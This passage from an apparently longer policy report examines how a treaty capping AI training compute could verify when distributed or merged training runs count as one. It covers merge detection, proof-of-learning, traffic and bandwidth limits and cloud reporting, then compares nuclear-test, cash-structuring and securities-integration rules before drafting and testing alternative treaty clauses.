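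Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, show how much a merged model's parameters reveal about its parents. Their tool samples the same positions in every model and looks for the mixture of candidate parents that best reproduces the merged one. If x₀ is the shared base model, the xᵢ are the other candidates and y is the merged model, the tool fits

y − x₀ ≈ sum of βᵢ × (xᵢ − x₀)

Subtracting the base model makes it easier to distinguish the models fine-tuned from it, because they are almost identical to one another but their changes from the base usually point in different directions. For one public model merged in the proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

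The tool still classed that case as ambiguous. It labels a model a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30 per cent of the mismatch left by the best single parent. The mixture removes nearly all of that mismatch for exact merges, about 40 per cent for merges followed by fine-tuning, and about 25 per cent for models that are only related to a candidate. So further training quickly weakens the evidence. Two of the three parents had also changed in nearly the same way, which makes their shares hard to separate. Replicas that train on shuffled parts of the same text may have this problem too, although an inspector needs to know only that they merged, not the proportions.

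The method also needs a model's true parents to be among the candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir left one out, the tool gave a weight of 0.44 to a more distant ancestor. An inspector with checkpoints from only one site could therefore see that something had come in from outside, but not from where. For DiLoCo, the candidates would have to include shared models from earlier rounds, because the outer momentum carries their changes forward.

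Tests of ancestry are more reliable, but they detect whether models are related rather than how often their runs synchronized. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) reports extremely strong statistical evidence of relatedness for all 69 related pairs among 21 models. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, separated descendants from independently trained models without error on their benchmarks. But ten copies of one model are related from the start, whether or not they later merge. Both tests also classify a model distilled from another's outputs as unrelated to it, so they would miss replicas that learn from each other's predictions.

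### Checking that the records are genuine

A developer could give inspectors false logs. Proof-of-learning is one safeguard. The developer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them, and inspectors rerun part of the training and compare the results. If the original run took in parameters from another site during that part, a rerun on its own data will not reach the next checkpoint. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates on-site inspection as deployable now but concludes that proof-of-learning still needs research.

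When merges are rare, inspectors should rerun a continuous stretch of training rather than single steps chosen at random. If the ten sites merge every 25 hours, each has 96 merges in 288,000 steps, so a randomly chosen step has a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing one. Inspectors would need to check about 9,000 single steps to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a merge. But any continuous stretch of 3,000 steps must contain one, and rerunning it would take only about 1 per cent of the site's compute.

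Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a cryptographic version. Before training, the developer publishes a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the starting parameters, the data and the model's design. It then publishes hashes of its calculations at every step, linked in a chain so that it can't change them later. Devices on the network independently record what the machines send each other. Inspectors can pick any step and, without seeing the model, demand a proof that the declared procedure produced the recorded result. Each proof also includes a running total of FLOP, which cannot exceed a declared maximum.

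The design would add an estimated 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, and a deployable proof of concept is an estimated 36 months away. But the design doesn't yet cover training across several data centres, the case that matters most for a synchronization rule.

### Traffic between machines

Inspectors can use network traffic to detect training even when they see no code. In ordinary data-parallel training, groups of chips exchange gradients as large as the model. In inference (running a finished model), each group only receives questions and sends answers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculated the difference for Llama 3.1 405B on groups of 128 H100s. Each group would exchange about 812 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds in training, or 131 gigabytes per second. Inference would need only about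 85 kilobytes per second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

They then assumed that a low-communication method could exchange a hundredth as much data each time, and do so a hundredth as often, which reduces the required bandwidth to 13.1 megabytes per second (MB/s). They suggested an illustrative limit of 0.125 MB/s between groups, which would slow even this kind of training about a hundredfold.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a small version of such a system. They connected two machines, each with two A100 chips, and measured the traffic between them. For ordinary training, they fine-tuned two language models, with 8 billion and 3.7 billion parameters. For inference, they generated text, images and short videos. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo, synchronizing the two machines every 500 steps.

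| Work | Traffic between the machines |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 2,000 to 3,000 MB/s, continuous |
| DiLoCo, H = 500 | bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, with no traffic in between |
| Generating images | peaks of about 0.7 MB/s |
| Generating text | about 0.01 MB/s |

DiLoCo reduced total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts still far exceeded the proposed alarm level of 1 MB/s. A second alarm would go off if traffic exceeded 2 gigabytes in an hour. Sarbakysh and Moskvin designed these alarms to distinguish training from inference, but the DiLoCo traffic also directly shows the synchronization interval, which is the time between bursts.

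They also proposed a hard limit of 1 MB/s, which they concluded would stop prohibited training from finishing in a reasonable time. They argued that an evader couldn't easily compensate by training for longer, because a reasonable limit would slow training perhaps a hundredfold. This seems more convincing for ordinary training than for DiLoCo. At 1 MB/s, sending 10 terabytes would take 116 days, but sending 100 gigabytes would take only 28 hours.

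The prototype has other weaknesses, most of which Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge. The monitoring software runs on the developer's own machines, so the developer could easily falsify its reports. The test used four chips and small models, which poorly represent a production data centre. It also used a basic form of DiLoCo, and better methods might train within the limit. Reinforcement learning and the training of small adapters may also need much less traffic than the training Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested.

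A more secure system would not rely on the developer to take the measurements. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a design for a gateway that hashes and timestamps everything entering or leaving a data centre. The developer would later have to show that its declared work accounts for the recorded traffic. The timestamps would be especially useful for a synchronization rule because they would date every merge that crossed the network.

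### The shortest interval a bandwidth limit allows

A hard limit on bandwidth also limits how often replicas can merge, because each merge has to move a certain amount of data:

shortest interval = (parameters × bytes per parameter) / (compression ratio × bandwidth)

A model with 250 billion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter. Sending it at 1 MB/s takes 500,000 seconds, or 5.8 days. With 146-fold compression, it takes 57 minutes. Covenant-72B achieved 146-fold compression relative to 4-byte numbers, so its method would take about 1.9 hours. The table is for a site that can send and receive at the same time and uses its whole connection for merging.

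| Bandwidth | Uncompressed (500 gigabytes) | Compressed 146-fold (3.4 gigabytes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.125 MB/s (Scher and Thiergart) | 46 days | 7.6 hours |
| 1 MB/s (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | 5.8 days | 57 minutes |
| 12.5 MB/s (a 100-megabit internet line) | 11 hours | 4.6 minutes |

The same limit of 1 MB/s could therefore rule out daily merging or allow 25 merges a day, depending on how well the developer compresses the updates. The minimum time between merges shrinks in proportion to the size of the model. Inspectors couldn't tell from compliance with the limit which side of a one-day cutoff a project was on.

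A bandwidth limit also works poorly with a frequency rule, because it pushes developers to merge less often, and the rule would count rarely merged training as separate runs. If ten sites could merge only every six days, a one-day cutoff would mean counting each site's compute separately. A regulator could still use the bandwidth limit to make training less efficient, but would need another way to add up the compute.

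Data centres would also need exceptions to a bandwidth limit. At Scher and Thiergart's limit, loading Llama 3.1 405B onto the chips would take about 75 days, so they suggest allowing periods of high bandwidth, for example once every 48 hours. But replicas could merge during these periods unless inspectors checked what passed through, because a connection fast enough to load a model can also load an averaged one. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending models through a server that the inspectors trust. They also note that loading a model only brings data in, whereas replicas that merge also have to send their changes out.

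When merges are rare, it is practical for couriers to carry parameters between sites on drives, and no traffic monitor or gateway would record the transfer. For cutoffs of a week or a month, inspectors would therefore have to control storage devices at the sites or rely on code and checkpoints.

### Jobs spread across cloud providers

A developer that rents chips may have no site of its own to inspect, but cloud providers keep records of what it rents. Seferis and Fist propose using these records to detect compute structuring. They assume that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training, that each verifies its customers' identities, and that all report large jobs to each other or to a central body.

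Seferis and Fist first sort each customer's jobs into training, possible training and other work, using the job's total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between machines. They deliberately set the thresholds low, suggesting that jobs above 10^24 operations be examined if the legal threshold is 10^26. Next, they add up jobs that run one after another, as well as parallel jobs that exchange more data than a limit, D. If a combined total is too large or the combined speed too high, an inspector investigates.

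The choice of the threshold D determines which parallel projects the method catches. Seferis and Fist would set D by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the expected number of gradient updates, then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude. The ten sites' 130-billion-parameter model takes up 260 gigabytes. Sending it at each of the 288,000 steps would total about 75,000 terabytes per site, while merging every 25 hours would total 25 terabytes. The method would miss the project if D were a thousandth of the full amount, or 75 terabytes, but catch it if D were a ten-thousandth, or 7.5 terabytes. With Covenant-72B's compression, the total would fall to about 0.3 terabytes, and the method would miss the project at either threshold. D is in effect a frequency cutoff measured in bytes, so better compression weakens it.

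Seferis and Fist are more optimistic. They argue that even a thousandfold reduction in communication leaves a detectable amount, that regular exchanges form a recognizable pattern, and that a training job normally has little reason to exchange data with the outside world. They acknowledge that the method fails in one case, when the pieces of a run can train almost independently. Two teams that merge their models once after several months come close to that case.

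Kryś and colleagues think data volumes and internet addresses might reveal parallel structuring, but that detection will be difficult unless providers share information. Because their method examines one customer at a time, regulators would first have to discover that ten apparently separate customers were working together.

An accurate classifier of individual jobs would show only that two jobs were both training, and inspectors would still need to find out whether they exchanged parameters. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents a classifier that recognizes training from a chip's built-in measurements. Its dataset includes 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised as something else. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) identifies a weakness in this approach: software under the operator's control reads the measurements.

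### Sites that nobody has declared

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* expects that under an agreement inspectors would know about large clusters, while a violator might have small secret data centres. Rahman rated the measures that governments could use against training spread across such sites:

| Measure | Effectiveness against private groups | Effectiveness against states | Burden on everyone else |
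| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring internet traffic | very low | very low | medium |
| Capping internet bandwidth | high | low | extreme |
| Chip registry with location checks | high | medium | low |
| Whistleblower programmes | high | low | very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | medium | medium | low |
| Challenge inspections at short notice | medium | medium | low |

Rahman recommends the last four and rejects the first two. The poor rating for traffic monitoring is compatible with the prototype's success in detecting DiLoCo from traffic alone, because the two studies examine different settings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin monitor links inside a declared facility whose operator claims to be doing only inference. Rahman considers hidden sites on the open internet, where inspectors don't know which connections to watch and can see only the volume and destination of the encrypted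 data.

Rahman estimates that each hidden site would need less than 40 megabits per second (5 MB/s). That is five times the prototype's alarm level, but the average American household connection could carry it, with 310 megabits per second for downloads and 57 for uploads.

Strict caps on connection speed would make evasion much more expensive if governments could impose them. In Rahman's simulations, reaching 10^25 FLOP on small sites takes $31 million of hardware with 100-megabit connections, $119 million with 30-megabit ones and $2.8 billion with 10-megabit ones. But 10 megabits per second is far below what ordinary households use, so a country's population would hardly accept such a limit, even though a data centre that only answers text queries can work within it. An evader with expensive chips could also easily pay for a faster line.

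None of the four recommended measures detects merges directly. A registry shows where chips are, and the memory limit forces an evader to use more sites, so both make discovery more likely. A site may contain code, checkpoints and the addresses of other sites, and Rahman expects that inspecting even one could expose the wider operation. That would counter an evader's claim that a small site was independent.

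Staff may be the best source of evidence on how often runs synchronize. Training across hundreds of sites needs people to buy, install and repair the equipment, and a technician may know how often a site sends its parameters, even if it ships them on a drive. Rahman suggests rewarding whistleblowers as the American securities regulator does, by paying them 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Rewards would work less well against a government, because its employees may be beyond the reach of another country's programme.

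Baker and colleagues would combine six layers of evidence so that a failure in one doesn't defeat the whole system: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The three that rely on people could provide some assurance fairly soon. It will probably remain possible to circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers are less interchangeable for checking a synchronization rule than for detecting training in general. A power meter can help show that a site is training, but showing when it merged its run with others probably requires a record of the exchanges or someone who knows about them.

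Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. They assume that training across scattered data centres will work with minimal loss, so verification has to reach small sites as well as large ones. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. For an agreement that counted merges, such access would mean stationing inspectors at declared sites with the right to copy checkpoints and rerun parts of the training.

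## What other rules could decide when several runs count as one?

A treaty could count runs as one when they contribute to the same finished model or when the same party controls them, or it could count chips and leave runs undefined. It could also keep a synchronization interval but let inspectors consider other evidence. Lawmakers in other fields have faced the same problem, because any limit gives people a reason to split their activity into smaller parts. Arms-control treaties specify when several nuclear explosions count as one, and American rules do the same for cash payments and securities offerings. All of these rules use time intervals, but for different reasons, some of which don't apply to training.

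### Nuclear explosions seconds apart

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) to limit each underground nuclear weapon test to 150 kilotons. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty (1976) set the same limit for individual explosions outside the weapon test sites, for purposes such as excavation. This treaty also needed a rule for groups of explosions, because engineers might want to set off several charges almost at once.

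The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty defines a group explosion as two or more explosions set off at most five seconds apart, at sites that can be connected by straight lines of at most 40 kilometres each. Because these lines can form a chain, twenty explosions in a straight line, each five seconds and 40 kilometres from the one before, would count as one group, even though the first and last would be 95 seconds and 760 kilometres apart. A group may have a total yield of up to 1,500 kilotons, but if the total exceeds 150 kilotons, the country must carry out the group explosion in a way that lets the other side identify each explosion and determine its yield.

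The US Department of State explained the reason in a briefing for its allies before the signing. When explosions are that close together, distant seismic instruments can't reliably measure each one separately. A country could therefore have hidden an oversized explosion in a group. For groups above 150 kilotons, the Soviet Union agreed for the first time to let foreign observers take measurements on its territory.

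The treaty's five-second interval therefore reflects what the instruments could resolve. Waiting six seconds between explosions didn't help an evader, because the instruments could then measure each one against the 150-kiloton limit. A developer who waits until just past a cutoff to merge replicas does benefit, because the resulting model is nearly the same but its compute counts as several smaller amounts. The reason for the treaty's interval doesn't apply to training, because the nuclear limit applied to each explosion and a compute cap applies to the total.

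Other parts of the treaty would be more useful. Its chain definition suits replicas that exchange parameters in pairs, since it would count them as one group even if some never exchange parameters directly. The treaty also allows a group to exceed the individual limit only if the other side can check each explosion in it. A compute treaty could let a developer's runs exceed the cap in total only if inspectors can confirm that the runs stay separate. The checks also become stricter as the group's total yield rises. Under the arrangements in the 1976 briefing, observers had no role below 100 kilotons, could measure every explosion in a group above 150, and could also install local seismometers above 500, where an undeclared explosion would be easier to hide.

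A later protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty defines a single weapon test more narrowly. Explosions count as one test, and their yields are added, if they all occur within a tenth of a second and within a circle two kilometres across. Two tests of more than 35 kilotons each may take place less than two seconds apart only if the countries agree on how to verify them. For two explosions of 100 kilotons in the same circle, this gives:

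| Time between the explosions | Treatment |
| --- | --- |
| up to 0.1 seconds | one test of 200 kilotons, prohibited |
| more than 0.1 but less than 2 seconds | two tests, lawful only with agreed verification |
| 2 seconds or more | two lawful tests |

The middle band is worth copying. A compute treaty could count replicas that merge daily as one run, and accept replicas that merge monthly as separate runs only after special verification. It should measure the time between successive merges, as the peaceful-explosions treaty does. If it measured from the first merge to the last, a one-day limit would miss a project that merges every day for 100 days.

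### Cash payments on different days

American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Under the federal regulation *Aggregation* (eCFR), a bank treats several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that the cash paid in, or the cash taken out, totals more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all of the bank's domestic branches count together. Cash deposited at night or on a weekend counts as received on the next business day.

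Because this rule uses a daily total to determine when banks must file a report, a customer could easily avoid it by depositing $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. A separate section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) therefore forbids structuring, which the eCFR defines to cover transactions of any amount, at one or more institutions and on one or more days, if the purpose is to evade the reporting rules.

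The one-day interval would be of little use in a compute treaty. It gives banks a mechanical test they can apply to huge numbers of customers, but inspectors would have far fewer large training projects to examine and could look at each more closely. The ban on structuring is more relevant, but its test of purpose would be harder to apply to training runs. Someone who splits $50,000 into six deposits has few innocent explanations, whereas a developer who merges every 25 hours can cite savings in bandwidth and energy. Mistakes would also be more harmful, since a lawful project may have to stop if an inspector wrongly adds up two training runs, while a bank that makes the same mistake with two deposits only files an unnecessary report.

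A rule for other businesses comes closer to what a treaty needs. *Reports relating to currency in excess of $10,000 received in a trade or business* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013) treats all transactions between the same payer and recipient within 24 hours as related. Transactions further apart are also related if the recipient "knows or has reason to know" that they form a connected series. The rule comes with worked examples:

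| Payments | One total? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $9,240 and $1,732.50 for two items at a one-day auction | yes | within 24 hours |
| $9,000 for gold coins on each of three days | only if the dealer has reason to know they are connected | more than 24 hours |
| $8,000 and $4,000 to a lawyer in successive months | yes | both pay for the same case |
| $3,000 bets at each of five racetrack windows | no | no window has reason to know about the others |

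The buyer's intentions don't matter at the auction. The coin dealer has to consider the evidence, but a customer can't avoid the rule simply by waiting a day. This structure would work for training because the interval only determines when inspectors need further evidence. It doesn't have to mark a real difference between one project and several.

The weakness in the racetrack example would also affect training, because five cloud providers that don't share information are in the same position as the five betting windows. In another example, two branches of a broker send their records to a central office, and the rule adds up their transactions.

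Customers can also split payments among companies. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), guidance from the US Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, supplements an earlier ruling about someone who owned three incorporated businesses. They had separate accounts and tax numbers, but the owner regularly used money from one to pay the others' expenses. Inspectors could look for similar links between training sites with different legal owners, such as a shared budget or staff.

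### Two securities offerings or one

A company that offers securities in the United States must register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) unless an exemption applies. Some exemptions limit how much the company may raise or who may buy, so a company could try to split one large offering into several exempt ones. The SEC treats the pieces as a single offering, which it calls "integration".

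In *Facilitating Capital Formation and Expanding Investment Opportunities by Improving Access to Capital in Private Markets* (2021), the SEC describes the five factors it identified in the 1960s for deciding this. Most of them have a fairly close equivalent in training:

| Factor for offerings | Possible equivalent for training runs |
| --- | --- |
| a single plan of financing | one budget and schedule |
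| the same class of security | the same model design and starting parameters |
| about the same time | overlapping dates |
| the same type of payment | none |
| the same general purpose | a plan to combine the results |

A test with several factors makes it hard for companies to predict what the regulator will decide. In 1982 the SEC added a safe harbour for one group of exemptions, under which offerings more than six months apart counted as separate. The 2021 rule replaced the five factors and shortened the gap to 30 days. Offerings closer together than that can still be separate, but unless another safe harbour applies, the company must be able to show that each one complies with the law on its own.

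Cash payments within 24 hours automatically count together, whereas securities offerings more than 30 days apart generally count separately. Whether later payments or closer offerings count together depends on the evidence. Under the current text in eCFR, the 30-day protection doesn't apply to offerings that technically comply but belong to a "plan or scheme to evade" registration.

The SEC argued that information now spreads much faster than in 1982, so market developments would probably dilute the effect of an earlier offer within 30 days. Several commenters on the proposal preferred 90 days, and one warned that a 30-day gap could make the whole doctrine meaningless. One exemption allows sales to 35 investors per offering who don't meet its wealth or professional standards, and the SEC was concerned that a company could reach about 420 of them a year through monthly offerings. It therefore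 limited such sales to 35 investors in any 90 days, or about 140 a year.

The reason for the 30-day gap doesn't apply to training. An offer may have little effect on the market after a month, but once replicas merge, each continues from parameters that contain what the others have learned, and no waiting period makes them independent again.

A limit on the total over a longer period is a better model. Under the crowdfunding exemption, for example, a company may raise at most $5 million in 12 months. Splitting the money among more offerings doesn't let the company raise more, so the limit doesn't depend on where one offering ends and the next begins. A treaty could similarly limit a developer's total FLOP over a period.

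### Three cases for testing a rule

The following cases assume a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

- Ten sites under one developer merge their replicas every day for 100 days. Each uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the project uses 2 × 10^24.
- A developer trains a model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP and copies the checkpoint. Each copy trains alone for two months, using another 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the developer then averages them once. Each copy has 9 × 10^23 FLOP behind it, and the average has 1.2 × 10^24.
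- A hobbyist averages two public models that strangers fine-tuned from the same base. The base took 9 × 10^23 FLOP and each fine-tuning took 6 × 10^22, so the merged model has 1.02 × 10^24 FLOP behind it. If the models have 70 billion parameters, the averaging itself takes only about 1.4 × 10^11 operations.

In each case, the separate models are within the cap and the merged model is above it.

### Adding up everything in the final model

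An ancestry rule would ignore how often replicas merge and count the compute behind the result, much as the European Commission does for models with combined weights. A treaty could say:

> A model's training compute is all the FLOP that anyone has used to train its parameters, or any earlier parameters copied or merged into them, counting each operation once.

The ten sites add 2 × 10^22 FLOP a day to their shared model, so they reach the cap after 50 days. The two copies exceed the cap when someone averages them, and so do the hobbyist's models.

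Until the two copies are merged, however, neither breaks the rule. The developer could finish all the training lawfully, move both copies to an undeclared computer and average them there. A rule that applies only at the merge may therefore come too late, especially since merging needs so little computation.

One reply is to require developers to include planned merges in the estimate they submit before training. An honest developer would then have to stop or change the project early. A dishonest one could leave out the merge, but the result would usually be worse than a single model trained with the same compute, because copies that split well before the end of training tend to average poorly. Frequent merging works much better, but it raises the total during training, while inspectors still have time to act. The late count is therefore less dangerous, except when a developer merges many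 short branches near the end of training, where a single merge works well.

The rule can also overstate what a merge achieves, because averaging the two copies may produce a much less capable model than a single run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP would. A treaty could apply a discount, but nobody has measured the right one for large models, and developers would have an interest in arguing for a large one. Counting the full amount is cruder but easier to enforce.

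People who merge public models would need to know how much compute went into each one and which parts the models share. Publishers could help by stating each model's total compute and its base model alongside the weights.

The ancestry rule doesn't cover models that learn only from each other's outputs, or separate experts that work together through a router.

### Common control or a common plan

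A treaty could instead look at who is doing the training, and whether the work belongs together:

> All training that one person controls, or that several persons carry out under a common plan, counts as one run if it takes place within any two-year period.

The ten sites count as one run from the first day. The two copies also count as one run if the developer trained the original checkpoint within the same two years. Their combined compute reaches the cap about 40 days after the split, 20 days before the developer plans to average them, so inspectors wouldn't have to wait for the merge. The hobbyist controls only the final averaging and had no plan with the strangers who trained the public models, so the rule doesn't add up those models' compute.

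This clause also covers models that are used together without being merged. A developer who trained ten expert models for use in one system, or ten models whose outputs would help train an eleventh, would have to count them all. If ten companies agreed to train one part each, the common plan would connect their runs even if the companies had no common owner.

But the words "one person controls" would make the rule extremely broad, because the cap would apply to all of a developer's training combined instead of to each model. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s reach the cap in two years, so any institution that trained on more chips than that throughout the period would exceed it, even if it trained hundreds of small, unrelated models. A university training on 160 H100s would reach the two-year cap in about 73 days.

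The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty suggests a way to soften this. A developer's runs could together exceed the cap if inspectors could confirm that no single run did and that the runs were not contributing to a common system. A weather model and a translation model would usually be easy to tell apart. The developer would need a much better explanation for ten language models with the same design, each trained on a different part of one dataset.

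This exception would make the rule workable, but also more like the SEC's old five-factor test. Inspectors would have to judge whether runs belonged together, and a developer might not know the answer before spending money on them. Requiring the developer to show that the runs were separate would at least make clear who had to supply the evidence.

The two-year period also needs a rule that counts the compute already used to train a checkpoint. Otherwise, a developer could wait for the period to expire and then continue training from the old parameters with a new compute allowance.

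### A presumption that other evidence can extend

A synchronization interval could still help if waiting longer didn't automatically make runs separate. Following the cash rule for businesses, a treaty could say:

> Inspectors shall presume that computations are one run if they exchange parameters at least once every 30 days. Inspectors shall treat other computations as one run if the people responsible knew, or had reason to know, that they were training parts of one system.

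"Exchanging" would have to include exchanges through an intermediary or in small pieces, since developers already use both. The exact interval would matter much less than under a pure cutoff. If the ten sites merged every 31 days instead of daily, the presumption would no longer apply, but other evidence could still show that they were conducting a single run.

That evidence could include a common starting checkpoint, a shared budget or instructions to staff. The division of the data might be especially revealing, because a developer would normally have little reason to split one general dataset into ten parts and train a separate language model on each unless they planned to average the models later.

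Daily merging makes the ten sites one run by presumption. The two copies train separately for two months, so their status depends on what the developer planned. If the project plan already included the final average, the developer knew that both were parts of one system, and they count as one run. But the developer may have trained them with different settings, intending to keep the better one, and decided to average them only after seeing the results. The clause would probably treat those copies as separate runs, because there was no single system at the time of training. The hobbyist's models would also be separate, because the strangers had no reason to expect the merge.

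Critics could say that the interval is now almost useless, because an evader would always wait more than 30 days, and inspectors would then have to prove a common project just as they would without the presumption. Developers would also lose the certainty of a fixed cutoff.

The interval would still save inspectors some work, because when runs merged frequently, they would only have to show that the exchanges took place, not what anyone intended. Evaders who merged less often would have to accept the loss in quality and also hide the connection between their runs. Developers who wanted certainty could ask for a decision before training starts. Under the MIRI draft, they would already need approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors could ask about planned merges during that review.

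A treaty would also need a forum for settling disputes. An American court can decide whether a coin dealer had reason to know that payments were connected, but two governments may not accept each other's account of what a developer knew. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty created a joint commission to discuss compliance and ambiguous situations. A similar body could help with ambiguous training projects, although each government would have an incentive to defend its own developers.

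The treaty could instead presume that a developer's related runs count as one if together they exceed the cap. The developer would then have to prove that they were separate, as a company must do for securities offerings close together in time. This would suit cases where the developer holds most of the evidence. It would be less suited to volunteers who know only their own part of a decentralised project.

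### Counting chips and leaving runs undefined

The remaining option avoids the definition of a run and regulates the hardware:

> No one may control AI chips with more combined computing capacity than 16 H100s, wherever the chips are, except in registered facilities where inspectors must approve their use.

Unlike the MIRI draft, this wording adds up all the chips that one person controls, so ten sets of 16 H100s would need registration even if they never exchanged anything. Inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether the sets were working "together". A memory limit could accompany the capacity limit, as in MIRI's amendment.

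At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, each of the ten sites would need about 23 H100s to finish in 100 days, so even one site would require registration. In the second case, each copy would need about 58 H100s to finish in two months. Both developers would therefore have inspectors on site. The hobbyist would probably use far fewer chips and remain outside the rule.

But registration alone doesn't decide whether these projects are lawful. An inspector at one of the ten sites would receive a request to train with 2 × 10^23 FLOP. That amount might be acceptable for an independent model but not as a tenth of the training for a much larger one. Inspectors would still need a rule for when to count the sites as one run. Without it, ten inspectors could each approve a share of the project, or each could apply a different test.

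A treaty could instead ration chip time. By the same estimate, 10^24 FLOP is about 280,000 H100-hours. If each operator were limited to that much training over two years, inspectors could add up the hours without knowing which job belonged to which run. But this is the common-control rule in different units, and it would restrict the university with 160 H100s just as severely.

The chip rule therefore suits a ban on nearly all training on registered chips better than a limit on very large models. Inspectors enforcing the ban could refuse every request, so they would only have to distinguish training from other work, and wouldn't need to know whether ten jobs were one run. If governments wanted to allow many medium-sized models but prevent a few very large ones, they would still need a way to tell ten medium-sized models from one large model in ten parts.

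Even under a near-total ban, people could evade a rule that counts chips by owner. Ten people who each control 16 H100s could claim to be independent while following a common plan. A treaty could also add together chips held under a common plan, but inspectors would then need the same evidence about people and money as under the other rules. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can at least locate and count them before training begins.

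The four clauses give these results:

| Rule | Ten sites merging daily | Two copies averaged once | Hobbyist's merge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything in the final model | one total, over the cap after 50 days | over the cap when averaged | over the cap when averaged |
| Common control or plan | one run, over the cap after 50 days | one run, over the cap before averaging | separate |
| Presumption with other evidence | one run by presumption, over the cap after 50 days | one run if the developer planned to combine them | separate |
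| Chips only | registration, with no rule for adding up the sites | registration, with no rule for adding up the copies | outside the rule |

A treaty could also combine the ancestry and common-plan rules. The ancestry rule would count the two copies together even if the developer decided to average them only after training, while the common-plan rule would cover experts and distillation, which the ancestry rule misses. With both rules, the treaty could drop the words about control and count only training under a common plan. The university's unrelated models would then no longer share one allowance.
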